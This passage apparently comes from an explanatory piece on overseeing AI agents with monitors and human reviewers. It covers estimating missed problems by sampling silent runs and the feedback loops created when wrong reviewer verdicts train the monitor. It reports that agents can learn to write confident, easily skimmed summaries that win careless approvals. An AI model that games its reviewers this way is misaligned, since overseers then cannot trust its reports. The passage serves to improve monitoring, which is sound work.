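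Checks on silent runs can correct this, but only if the team weights them properly. For example, reviewers might confirm 120 alarms, then read 100 of the 10,000 silent runs at random and find two problems. If the team simply adds the two samples together, the monitor appears to have caught 120 of 122 problems, a recall of 98%. But each silent run they read represents 100 silent runs, so the best estimate is 200 missed problems and a recall of 38%. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the true number of misses could be anywhere from about 24 to 700. That range is far too wide for fine-tuning a threshold, but it is enough to show that raising the threshold further would be unwise.

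Mistaken verdicts also cause trouble when the team trains the monitor on them. If a reviewer used to false alarms dismisses six of 20 real problems, the monitor learns not to flag similar cases. Later reviewers will see fewer of them and have less chance to notice the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar loop for the agents themselves. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, approvals from tired reviewers can train an agent to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make further careless approvals more likely.

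A second reviewer can recheck some of the dismissals before they become training data. The team can also keep a set of settled cases that it never uses for tuning, including examples of the kinds of misconduct that seldom raise alarms. If the monitor catches fewer of those cases after an update, the team should undo the update, even if reviewers like the shorter queue.
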